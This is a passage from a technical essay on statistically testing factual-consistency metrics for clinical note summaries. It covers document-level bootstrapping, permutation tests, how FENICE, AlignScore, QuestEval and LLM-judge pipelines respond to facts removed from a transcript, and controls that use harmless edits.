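which gives 0.09 when r is −0.99. The correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.997 for p to fall below 0.05. Random averages would give a correlation beyond ±0.90 about 29% of the time. With four points, the formula is simply p = 1 − |r|, so including the unedited summaries as a fourth level could have lowered the p-value to about 0.01 for the same correlation.

Averaging also removes most of the noise. Suppose a metric's correlation with N is only −0.10 for individual summaries. If a researcher averages 500 independent scores at each level, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance increases 500 times, and the correlation between N and the averages becomes about −0.91. GO FIGURE used the same 500 sources at every level and averaged five runs, which should reduce the noise further. A level-mean correlation can show that a metric responds on average over many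 documents, but not whether it works on one note.

Some summaries also had fewer errors than intended, because they contained nothing suitable to change. With entity errors on XSum, the three levels averaged 0.59, 1.14 and 1.61 errors. This hardly affects the correlation, because the levels are still almost evenly spaced, but it changes the slope. BLANC-Help's score fell by about 0.22 for each intended error but 0.42 for each actual one.

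Gabriel and colleagues then tested the metrics on 250 model-written summaries from XSum and 250 from SAMSum. The metrics' correlations with the annotated level of error ranged from −0.17 to +0.07 on XSum and from −0.14 to +0.03 on SAMSum. Only two of the 20 correlations had p-values below 0.05, and we would expect one by chance.

The type of error only partly explains the difference between −1 and nearly 0. The strong correlations were computed from averages over hundreds of summaries, and the weak ones from individual summaries. Disagreement between annotators probably also weakened the correlations for individual summaries. On a sample of 30 summaries, agreement between three annotators was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fairer comparison would also use individual scores for the summaries with artificial errors.

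Li and colleagues repeated the level-mean test with nine metrics on CNN/DailyMail. Every correlation was between −0.96 and −1.00, so the test hardly distinguished between the metrics. But the same metrics' correlations with human judgments in three other collections of CNN/DailyMail summaries ranged from 0.15 for SummaQA to 0.72 for QAFactEval, both question-answering metrics.

### Resampling whole documents

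A correlation from one set of documents is only an estimate of what the metric would achieve on others. The standard confidence interval for Pearson's r assumes independent observations, but versions of the same document share a summary and most of their words. Fifty documents with four versions each give 200 scores from only 50 independent sources.

The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole documents:

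1. List the documents, keeping all the versions and scores of each one together.
2. Draw the same number of documents at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Treat each copy as a separate document and compute the chosen correlation.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

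For the steady metric, one draw might contain documents A, A and B, and another might contain A, A and C. The pooled correlation is −0.43 for the first and −0.23 for the second, but the within-document correlation is −1 for both. Three documents are far too few for a real interval, but the example shows how much a pooled correlation can depend on which documents are sampled.

Resampling individual versions instead of whole documents would give the wrong interval, which can be too wide or too narrow. The steady metric has a slope of −0.05 in every document, so resampling whole documents always gives the same slope. Resampling single versions would break up the documents and make this slope look uncertain. If a metric responds well to some documents and badly to others, resampling versions will usually make the interval too narrow.

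Software for repeated-measures correlation needs care because the bootstrap that Bakdash and Marusich describe keeps every individual and resamples the observations within each one. In a removal test, this would estimate the uncertainty for the documents tested, but not for new ones.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how well different intervals predict results on new data. Using human scores for summaries that many systems had written from the same documents, they split the systems and documents in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other half.

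For correlations between system averages, resampling only the documents gave intervals that contained the new result just 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling both systems and documents raised this to between 82% and 98%. The standard formula did badly on the average of per-document correlations because its intervals were so wide that they contained the new result every time.

A removal test has levels of N instead of systems, and the researcher chooses these levels, so there's usually no need to resample them. Resampling is still needed for anything else that could have been different. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) reports that confidence intervals widened when the researchers resampled SummEval's 11 reference summaries for each text as well as the texts themselves. In a removal test, a different choice of facts or a different rewriting of the transcript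 could also change the result. A researcher can only measure this variation by making several versions of the transcript at each N.

Metrics that use language models add another source of variation, because they may score the same input differently each time. Herserant and Guigue ran G-Eval on SummEval with two open-weight models. G-Eval's Spearman correlation with human ratings of fluency was −0.01 with one model and −0.07 with the other, compared with a published value of 0.44. A confidence interval from one set of scores wouldn't account for such differences. It's better to score each version several times and to report results for different models separately.

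Even with good methods, confidence intervals can be very wide. In one dataset with 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles, Deutsch, Dror and Roth found a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and human ratings of the systems. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also reports large intervals for such correlations, which shrink considerably with more data.

### Comparing two metrics

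The difference between two metrics' correlations can be much more certain than either correlation alone, because both metrics score the same documents and an unusual document may raise or lower both correlations together. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is therefore not enough to compare the metrics.

A paired bootstrap accounts for this. For each random draw of documents, the researcher computes both correlations and records the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, that is good evidence that one metric is better on documents of this kind.

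A permutation test instead estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the two metrics were interchangeable. The researcher puts both metrics on the same scale and in the same direction, then flips a coin for each document. If it lands heads, the researcher swaps the two metrics' scores for all versions of that document. After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the original.

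With three documents, there are eight possible combinations of swaps. The steady metric has a stronger within-document correlation than the noisy one in all three documents, but two of the eight combinations give a difference this large in one direction or the other. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, which is the lowest possible with three documents, however different the metrics are. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six documents.

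Williams' test is a common alternative that uses a formula to compare two correlations that share a variable, such as N. It assumes normally distributed data, and its usual form treats every row as independent. It can also miss real differences when correlations are modest. Deutsch and colleagues made a worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random part of each summary, then counted how often each test detected that the normal version was better. The permutation test did so most often, and Williams' test almost never did.

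They also applied Williams' test to 231 comparisons between translation metrics, whose correlations with human scores averaged about 0.9. The test found 81 significant differences, but only three when they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6. The correlations on Leave-N-out are lower still, so the test would probably miss many differences there.

Comparing many metrics makes it likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. BN and colleagues list results for 19 metrics and variants, which makes 171 possible pairs. If all 19 were equally good, testing every pair with a threshold of 0.05 would still find about nine differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0003 here. This is strict, so it makes more sense to choose a few important comparisons before looking at the results.

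The highest score in a long list is also likely to be too high. If 19 equally good metrics had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.07 better than it was. This overestimate would be smaller for metrics tested on the same documents, because their errors would be similar. BN and colleagues also used Leave-N-out to develop some of their metrics, which could favor those metrics. A fair final comparison needs documents that were not used to develop or choose the metrics.

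### What Leave-N-out's "± S.D." covers

BN and colleagues report each result as a mean correlation "± S.D." over three trials, and say they computed the standard deviation by bootstrapping. They don't explain what changed between trials, whether they resampled transcripts or whole visits, or how many samples they drew.

ROUGE-1 gives the same score every time it compares the same two texts, but its result on Leave-N-out still has a standard deviation of 0.04. Rerunning the metric can't cause this variation, so at least part of it must come from resampling the data.

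The published standard deviations also match those expected from n independent observations, which for Pearson's r are roughly (1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1). With 570 transcripts, this formula gives 0.04 for a correlation near zero and 0.03 for one of 0.45. For the 2,500 XSum summaries that BN and colleagues also tested, it gives 0.02. They may therefore have resampled individual transcripts and summaries as if they were independent, although the match doesn't prove it.

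The standard deviation of 0.00 for one metric tested on model-written clinical notes is probably a misprint, because two close variants have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11.

A standard deviation is narrower than a 95% interval. If the estimated standard deviation of 0.04 is right, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.51. The four highest correlations on Leave-N-out lie between 0.42 and 0.45, so without a paired test there's no good reason to rank one of these metrics above another.

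## Which metrics track the number of removed facts?

On Leave-N-out, the metrics that follow N most closely split the note into separate facts before checking it. Splitting isn't enough, though, because one way of checking the facts did no better than comparing whole sentences. BN and colleagues report these absolute Pearson correlations with N:

| Metric | What it does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
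| FENICE | Splits the note into facts and tests whether the transcript entails each one | 0.45 |
| Extraction and alignment | Lists the facts in both texts and counts the note's facts that have no match | 0.42–0.43 |
| Counting prompt | Asks a language model how many errors the note contains | 0.34 |
| Extraction and lookup | Lists the note's facts and looks for each one in the full transcript | 0.07–0.22 |
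| SummaC-ZS | Tests whether any single line of the transcript entails each sentence of the note | 0.20 |
| AlignScore | Compares each sentence of the note with long chunks of the transcript | 0.15 |
| Listing prompt | Asks a language model to list the errors | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 | Counts shared words | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | Pairs words with similar meanings | 0.01 |

Given the uncertainty in each result, the order of neighboring rows means little, but chance can't easily explain the gap between FENICE and SummaC-ZS.

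### Comparing words

ROUGE-1 has to compare the note with the edited transcript, since comparing the note with itself would give the same score at every N. But notes and conversations use different words. Mr Hill says "high blood pressure" and his note says "hypertension", so removing his answer doesn't remove any words the two texts share, and the score barely changes.

BERTScore is designed to avoid this by comparing meanings. It pairs each word of one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021, *QuestEval*). If "high blood pressure" is removed from one text, "hypertension" in the other pairs with the next most similar term, such as "cholesterol". If its similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as a result, the average for a 490-word note falls by only 0.0004.

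BERTScore changes just as little when researchers edit the summary instead of the source document. *CTest-Metric* (2026) adds errors to reports of CT scans. At the highest error level, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, while GREEN, a metric designed for radiology reports, fell by 0.61.

### One score per sentence

Entailment models make mistakes when they read a whole document at once. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model gave a 91% probability that a document entailed a summary, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

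SummaC therefore pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence. The simplest version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages them. In the same example, the highest probabilities were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score was 0.67. Another version, SummaC-Conv, sorts all the probabilities for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses learned weights to turn the bin counts into one score. This makes it less sensitive than SummaC-ZS to a single extreme value.

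Comparing single summary sentences with single source sentences suits news articles better than conversations. The summary sentence "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" draws on several lines of Mr Hill's transcript, and no single line entails all of it. Its score is probably low before any facts are removed, so removing them can't lower it much.

AlignScore should do better on this point. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), long enough to hold a question and its answer. The metric scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence, and averages these scores across sentences.

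Its correlation was still only 0.15. One reason may be that it overlooks small differences. When Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Yet changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in another claim lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

Even a sentence-level metric that made no mistakes would have trouble with this test. If it gives a sentence 1 when the source supports all of it and 0 otherwise, then

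drop in score = sentences that lose at least one fact ÷ sentences in the note

In a 48-sentence note, removing five facts from five different sentences lowers the score by 0.10. If the five facts come from only two sentences, the score falls by 0.04, because a sentence's score can't fall any further after it loses one fact. Ordinary differences between notes could easily hide changes this small.

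### How FENICE works

Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, check facts instead of sentences, and they don't assume that the evidence for a fact sits in one place:

1. A language model splits the summary into atomic facts, which they call claims.
2. An entailment model compares each claim with each source sentence. The score is the probability that the sentence entails the claim minus the probability that it contradicts it. FENICE keeps the best-scoring sentence.
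3. A second program finds other expressions in the source for the same person or thing. FENICE substitutes these into the sentence and scores it again, so "the 24-years-old player" can become "Billy Vunipola".
4. If the score is still below 0.8, FENICE tries every run of five consecutive sentences, and then the whole source, and takes the highest score.
5. The final score is the average over all the claims.

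In Mr Hill's full transcript, a five-sentence passage can include both "Any other conditions?" and his answer. Once the editor removes the question and answer, no passage should entail "has hypertension". Most passages don't contradict it either, so the claim's best score should be close to 0. The average over K claims then falls by about 1/K for each removed fact, as it should.

Splitting the summary into claims is only a small part of what makes FENICE work. Scirè and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on news summaries, where 50% is chance:

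| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summary sentences against single source sentences | 55.9% |
| Claims instead of summary sentences | 58.8% |
| With substituted names and descriptions | 61.5% |
| With longer passages | 71.6% |

The longer passages helped most. They may help even more with conversations, where speakers often spread one fact over several turns, but testing this would require running the same experiment on Leave-N-out.

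FENICE takes the highest score from any passage, including the whole source, so one mistakenly high score is enough to hide a missing fact. SummaC's example shows that an entailment model can wrongly accept a claim when it reads a whole document.

### Why QuestEval can miss a removal

In QuestEval, a model writes questions about the names and nouns in the summary, and a second model answers them from the source. The precision score is the average word overlap between these answers and the summary's own. QuestEval also writes questions from the source, weights them by importance, and checks whether the summary answers them, which gives a recall score. The final score is

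2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Removing facts from the source changes both precision and recall. Suppose the metric generates ten questions from the summary and can answer all of them from the source. It also generates 40 equally important questions from the source and can answer ten of them from the summary. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, so the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.40.

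An editor then removes two facts, which eliminates one question each. Precision falls to 0.8, recall to 8/38, and the score to 0.33. But if the editor also cuts some small talk that had produced eight unanswered questions, recall rises to 8/30 and the score returns to exactly 0.40, so it no longer reflects the two missing facts.

Word overlap also fails to match different names for the same thing. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have an overlap of zero. So do "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". If Mr Hill's diagnosis already scores zero while it is in the transcript, removing it can't lower the score.

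Using only the precision half of the score would make more sense for a removal test. On SummEval, precision alone had a correlation of 0.465 with human consistency ratings, compared with 0.420 for the full score and 0.305 for recall alone.

### Counting errors and listing them

Prompting for the number of errors reached 0.34, but prompting for a list of them reached only 0.13. This is odd, because a model that can count the errors should presumably be able to list them.

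Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tested *RT4CHART*, a system that checks answers against retrieved documents. They compared the full system with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to mark the unsupported text directly. The prompt was almost as good at deciding whether an answer contained any error, with an F1 score of 0.727 against 0.776, but far worse at marking the right words, at 0.081 against 0.404. A model may be able to tell that an answer contains an error without being able to locate it.

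Models of that period were also bad at listing what one text has and another lacks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extra reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 69.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. They suspect that these models' attention mechanism works poorly when the relevant part of a text is a gap.

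The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to find one unsupported fact in a long note. The comparison with clinical notes isn't exact, because AbsenceBench requires exact lines and a note paraphrases the conversation. Today's models may do much better.

### Extraction and alignment, step by step

BN and colleagues designed a pipeline that compares two lists of facts:

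1. A language model lists the atomic facts in the transcript.
2. It does the same for the note.
3. The pipeline looks for a match in the transcript's list for each fact in the note. Either a language model decides what matches, or a program turns each fact into a vector of numbers and accepts a match if the cosine similarity is above 0.75. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, which means that the facts are probably similar in meaning.
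4. The score is the number of facts in the note that have no match.

In this invented example, the editor has removed three facts from Mr Hill's transcript: his hypertension, his penicillin allergy and his aspirin allergy. The transcript still mentions his father's high blood pressure.

| Fact listed from the note | Closest fact listed from the transcript | Similarity | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
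| Is 35 years old | Turned 35 on Saturday | 0.88 | Match | Match |
| Has knee pain | Knee has been sore since a run | 0.82 | Match | Match |
| Has hypertension | Father has high blood pressure | 0.79 | Match | One error |
| Is allergic to penicillin and aspirin | Takes ibuprofen for his knee | 0.48 | One error | Two errors |
| Will have an X-ray | Will have an X-ray | 1.00 | Match | Match |
| Will return in two weeks | Will have an X-ray | 0.45 | One error | Match |

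The pipeline counts two errors, but there are three. It accepts the father's blood pressure as evidence for the son's. It counts the two allergies as one error because the model didn't split them, which is the kind of undercounting that BN and colleagues report. The last row is a false alarm, because the doctor did ask Mr Hill to come back in two weeks but the model left this out when it listed the transcript's facts.

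Having a language model do the matching would probably fix the first mistake, but not the other two, because they happen before the matching begins. Changing the threshold to 0.85 would make the program correctly reject the father's blood pressure, but it would also reject the correct match for knee pain.

### Why did alignment beat lookup?

The lookup version searches for each of the note's facts in the transcript itself, instead of in a list of the transcript's facts. Its correlations were only 0.07 to 0.22, at best about half those of alignment. It should have an advantage, because it can't lose evidence, such as Mr Hill's follow-up visit, while making a list.

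BN and colleagues suggest that the list gives the model less to search through. This is plausible, but the transcripts aren't very long. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) reports that the conversations in one ACI-Bench test set average about 1,230 tokens, only 2.5 times the length of the notes. Language models from 2024 could process texts many times longer.

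Experiments with newer models also suggest that the amount of source text matters only a little. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in answers based on retrieved passages. A model given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full source. With the shortened source, false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

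Checking claims against the full source can even help a metric detect statements without any support, which are the errors that a removal test creates. RT4CHART first checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the source and then against the whole source. On the larger of its two datasets, the second step raised the F1 score for these statements by 0.205 but left the overall score unchanged.

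Another possible explanation is that alignment checks whether the transcript's list of facts contains the same fact as the note, while lookup checks whether the transcript supports it. If an editor removes Mr Hill's hypertension from the transcript but overlooks a clue like his lisinopril, lookup may infer the hypertension and accept the note, while alignment finds no match and reports an error. Alignment then agrees with N only because it doesn't infer the hypertension from the lisinopril.

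An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the text and the question independently. The same model would check the same facts from the note in four ways:

| | "Is this fact stated here?" | "Does this text support the fact?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Full transcript** | Strict lookup | Ordinary lookup |
| **List of extracted facts** | Ordinary alignment | Lenient alignment |

If the amount of text matters more, the list should do better than the transcript with both questions, and adding irrelevant small talk to the transcript should widen the gap. If the question matters more, the strict version should do better with both texts. Clinicians could then review the facts on which the methods disagree, to see whether lookup was missing errors or finding evidence that the editor had failed to remove.

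### How good are the new metrics?

BN and colleagues conclude that detectors made for general text struggle with clinical hallucinations. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a later paper that cites the study as its authors' own work, describes these detectors as failing. That description fits the Leave-N-out results for SummaC-ZS and AlignScore, but not for FENICE, which had the highest correlation with the number of removed facts even though Scirè and colleagues had tested it on news and stories.

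FENICE was also developed without the dataset, while BN and colleagues developed their language-model detectors using hallucinations made by removing facts. The detectors' near tie with FENICE is therefore less impressive than it looks.

They present explainability as another advantage of counting facts, and a list of unmatched facts is certainly more useful to a clinician than a score of 0.71. But FENICE offers a similar explanation by showing which passage supports each claim and which claims have no support. The new pipeline's clearest advantage is that it returns an error count, which a hospital can compare directly with a clinician's.

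None of the correlations is high. With a correlation of 0.43, a linear relationship with N accounts for about 18% of the variance in the scores (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Metric error explains only part of the other 82%, because differences between the notes also weaken a pooled correlation. Without results for each document, it's impossible to tell how much the metrics could improve.

These results come from 2024 language models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Leave-N-out with models from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on related problems uses different designs. *PROSE* (2026) deletes facts from legal cases and strictly limits other evidence for the same point, but it tests verdicts rather than summary metrics. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) inserts errors instead of removing facts.

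The experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They also removed only the three sentences nearest each claim from the source, and false alarms nearly tripled. In a removal test, many of these would count as correct detections because the evidence for the claims was gone. This suggests that newer models detect missing support, but the experiment used only one level of removal, so it can't show whether their scores track the number of removed facts.

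A newer model won't necessarily do better in the same pipeline. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, the F1 score rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on one dataset but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on the other. GLM-4.7 found over 98% of the faulty answers in both, but on the second it also flagged many more answers without faults.

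## Can a metric score well or badly for the wrong reason?

FENICE's correlation of 0.45 with N means that its scores tend to change as facts are removed from the transcript, but the missing facts may not be the cause. A metric's scores could change because the transcript was rewritten, or the metric could have an unfair advantage because it was built in the same way as the test. A metric could also do badly because its language model already contains the removed fact, or because it doesn't detect that something is missing.

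### Harmless edits as a control

In Leave-N-out, a language model rewrote every transcript that is missing facts, but the N = 0 versions are the unedited originals. BN and colleagues link FENICE's result to "significant textual alterations" in the data. The metric may be good at detecting large losses of facts, or it may be reacting to the alterations themselves.

A metric that only recognized edited text could do well. Suppose it gives 0 to an original transcript and 1 to any edited one, whatever the editor removed. With one version at each N from 0 to 3, its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with N.

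A harmless edit of the same size can expose such a metric. There are two main ways to make one for Mr Hill's visit:

- Paraphrase the lines that the removal would change. "High blood pressure. I take lisinopril for it" might become "My blood pressure runs high, so I'm on lisinopril."
- Remove something that the note never mentions, such as a remark about parking.

It makes sense to use both a paraphrase and a deletion as controls, because the paraphrase matches the removal in place and amount of rewording, and the deletion matches it in length. The paraphrase shouldn't borrow the note's words. If the note says "hypertension", changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in the source would raise the score of any metric that counts shared words. Deleting a clinical detail that the note leaves out matches the removal better than deleting small talk.

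If H_N is the transcript after a harmless edit as large as the one that removed N facts, then

removal change = M(D_N, S) − M(D_0, S)

harmless change = M(H_N, S) − M(D_0, S)

net effect = removal change − harmless change = M(D_N, S) − M(H_N, S)

In this invented example, two metrics score a note with ten facts, two of which the editor has removed from the transcript:

| | Original | Facts removed | Harmless edit | Removal change | Harmless change | Net effect |
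|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Metric B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

Metric B seems more sensitive to the missing facts, but most of its drop also occurs when no facts are missing. A score that reports the share of supported facts should ideally show a net effect of −0.20.

The original's score cancels out of the net effect but is still worth reporting because it shows how much editing in general changes the metric's score. The researcher also needs a harmless edit for each N, because removing five facts takes more rewriting than removing one. If the scores of the harmless versions correlate with N, the amount of editing is affecting the metric's score.

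The subtraction assumes that the effects of rewriting and of removing facts add together, which isn't always true. If rewriting alone takes a score almost to zero, removing facts can't lower it much further, and the net effect will look too small.

A stricter control rewords the fact in the transcript so that it no longer matches the wording in the note. If Mr Hill says "I'm five years past thirty" instead of "I turned 35", the transcript no longer contains the number in the note but still supports his age. A metric that penalizes this edit as much as a real removal is probably matching words.

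### How stable are the metrics under harmless edits?

The best published evidence comes from edits to summaries. It shows which metrics are easily disturbed, but we can't use it to predict exactly how a metric will respond to an edited source.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a model that scores text by answying yes-or-no questions) and a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a consistency score. They used model-written summaries containing errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. Then they had a GPT-4 model reword the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and stay about the same after the rewording.

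Only the GPT-4o-mini prompt consistently gave higher scores after corrections without being too sensitive to rewording. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores did not really improve after the corrections, and SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to rewording. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to harmless negations. For example, one rewrite changed an author who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to one who "did not realize" that it wasn't. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of the rewritten summaries, so a few may contain real errors.

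One of the edits adds an irrelevant sentence from the source to the summary, which should raise the score only slightly. If one of a summary's K facts is unsupported, correcting it raises the share of supported facts by 1/K, while adding a supported fact raises it by 1 ÷ [K(K + 1)]. With four facts, the gains are 0.25 and 0.05. But for many of the metrics, adding the sentence raised the score at least as much as the correction did.

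Ramprasad and Wallace also found phrases that raise scores without adding information. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's highest-scoring summaries, which led them to "the document discusses". This phrase isn't a complete sentence, but SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck all scored it more than 0.2 higher, on average, than the actual summaries. They also tried sentences that only assert that the summary agrees with the document.

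Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised these four metrics' scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did. AlignScore's score for one claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The gains were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models like GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. Scores from the GPT-4o-mini prompt hardly changed.

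A removal test can't detect this weakness because the summary stays the same. A metric could therefore follow N closely and still be easy to fool with an empty phrase.

To see how far metrics depend on surface features, the same researchers trained a small classifier on features like word overlap and summary length relative to the source. All six metrics did best on summaries that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, and did poorly on those where it was confidently wrong. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same surface features. But the classifier may have disagreed with some human labels because the labels themselves were wrong, and such errors would make even a perfect metric look worse.

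In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewording test on long documents. GPT-4o made seven kinds of edit to 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of human rights judgments, and 100 long answers based on computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. The researchers scored each summary sentence against the most similar source passages and kept the best score.

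The scores were least stable on the legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's average by 0.14. A perfect sentence-level metric would drop by only 0.10 if five sentences in a 48-sentence note lost their support. If rewording the transcript shifts AlignScore's average as much as the paraphrasing did, that shift could easily hide the effect of the missing facts.

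Averages can also make a metric look more stable than it is, because rises and falls cancel out. SummaC-ZS's average score barely changed after paraphrasing, but across all the edits, the average size of its changes on legal text was the second largest of any metric, after AlignScore's. A removal test should therefore report the average absolute change after harmless edits as well as the average change.

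The large drops after negation are harder to interpret. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare the edited summaries with the originals. It classed 54% to 68% of sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most 5% for any other edit. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in the example they print, the original says that a type of model learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the negated version says that it doesn't.

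If many of the negated summaries are actually wrong, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave them lower scores. AlignScore's average for the computer science answers fell only from 0.21 to 0.20 after negation, which may reflect undetected errors rather than stability. Edits meant to be harmless therefore need the same fact-by-fact check as removals.

### When the judge already knows the fact

A language model used as a judge may accept a statement because it matches the model's training data, even if the source doesn't support it. Suppose an editor removes the year 2016 from an article about the London mayoral election. The model may still accept the year in the summary, so the summary's score won't fall.

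Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each true claim has a false counterpart and an altered article that supports the false version. This allowed them to make either claim the supported one:

| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual article | True claim | False claim |
| Altered article | False claim | True claim |

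GPT-4o-mini should have given the supported summary the higher score in both rows. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases with factual articles and in 3.1% of cases with altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true.

That is still rare, but these percentages count only reversals in order. A judge might score the supported claim 0.9 and the unsupported one 0.6 instead of 0.1. The order would still be right, but in a removal test the score would fall by much less than it should. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller with altered articles.

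Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects in question answering. They had 13 language models judge answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a different reference and asked the models to judge by that. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than giving the same verdict every time. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets.

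The cause seems to be the answers the judges would give on their own. When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that matched those answers, the loss almost disappeared. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Models trained to reason did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost at most 13.8 points, compared with up to 49.3 for Qwen3-30B itself.

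Some of the random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. The experiment also tested short answers, not summaries. Still, GPT-5's results suggest that this problem is largely gone in newer judges, at least when the reference clearly states a different answer. But in a removal test, the source usually doesn't mention the removed fact, so nothing in it contradicts the judge's memory.

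Prior knowledge should matter less for clinical notes, since general knowledge doesn't include the blood pressure of a patient like Mr Hill. But ACI-Bench has been public since 2023, so a judge model's training data may include the original conversations.

One way to check is to give the judge each fact in the note with an empty transcript. If it still accepts a fact, it isn't relying on the source, and the researcher should report results for that fact separately. Another way is to change a detail in both the transcript and the note before the test. If the researcher changes Mr Hill's age to 47 in both, a judge that has memorized the original visit has no basis for accepting the new age once the editor removes it from the transcript.

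### When nothing marks the gap

Language models can also have trouble noticing that something is missing. Fu and colleagues tested this with AbsenceBench, a set of 4,302 tasks in which a model compares a complete text with a shortened copy. The texts are poems, number sequences and code changes. Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning had the highest average F1 score, 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes, although a simple program could solve every task by comparing the lines.

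The three models that also looked for inserted lines found them with scores of at least 86.2%, even on code, and scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deleted lines. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem even without the original, whereas an unsupported diagnosis in a clinical note looks like any other diagnosis.

Fu and colleagues tested their idea that the models' attention mechanism struggles with gaps by putting a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation, but the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help even if the explanation were wrong.

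The models' lower scores when fewer lines were missing may also be partly due to how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5% of those still present. In a 100-line poem, its F1 score is 71% if ten lines are missing and 86% if 50 are, even though it judges each line equally well. The low scores with few omissions therefore don't prove that a metric will overlook the first fact removed from a transcript.

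Unlike AbsenceBench, a removal test never gives the metric the complete transcript. The metric compares the edited transcript with the note, which still contains the removed fact. It can therefore check whether the transcript supports a statement such as "has hypertension", without having to detect a gap in the conversation.

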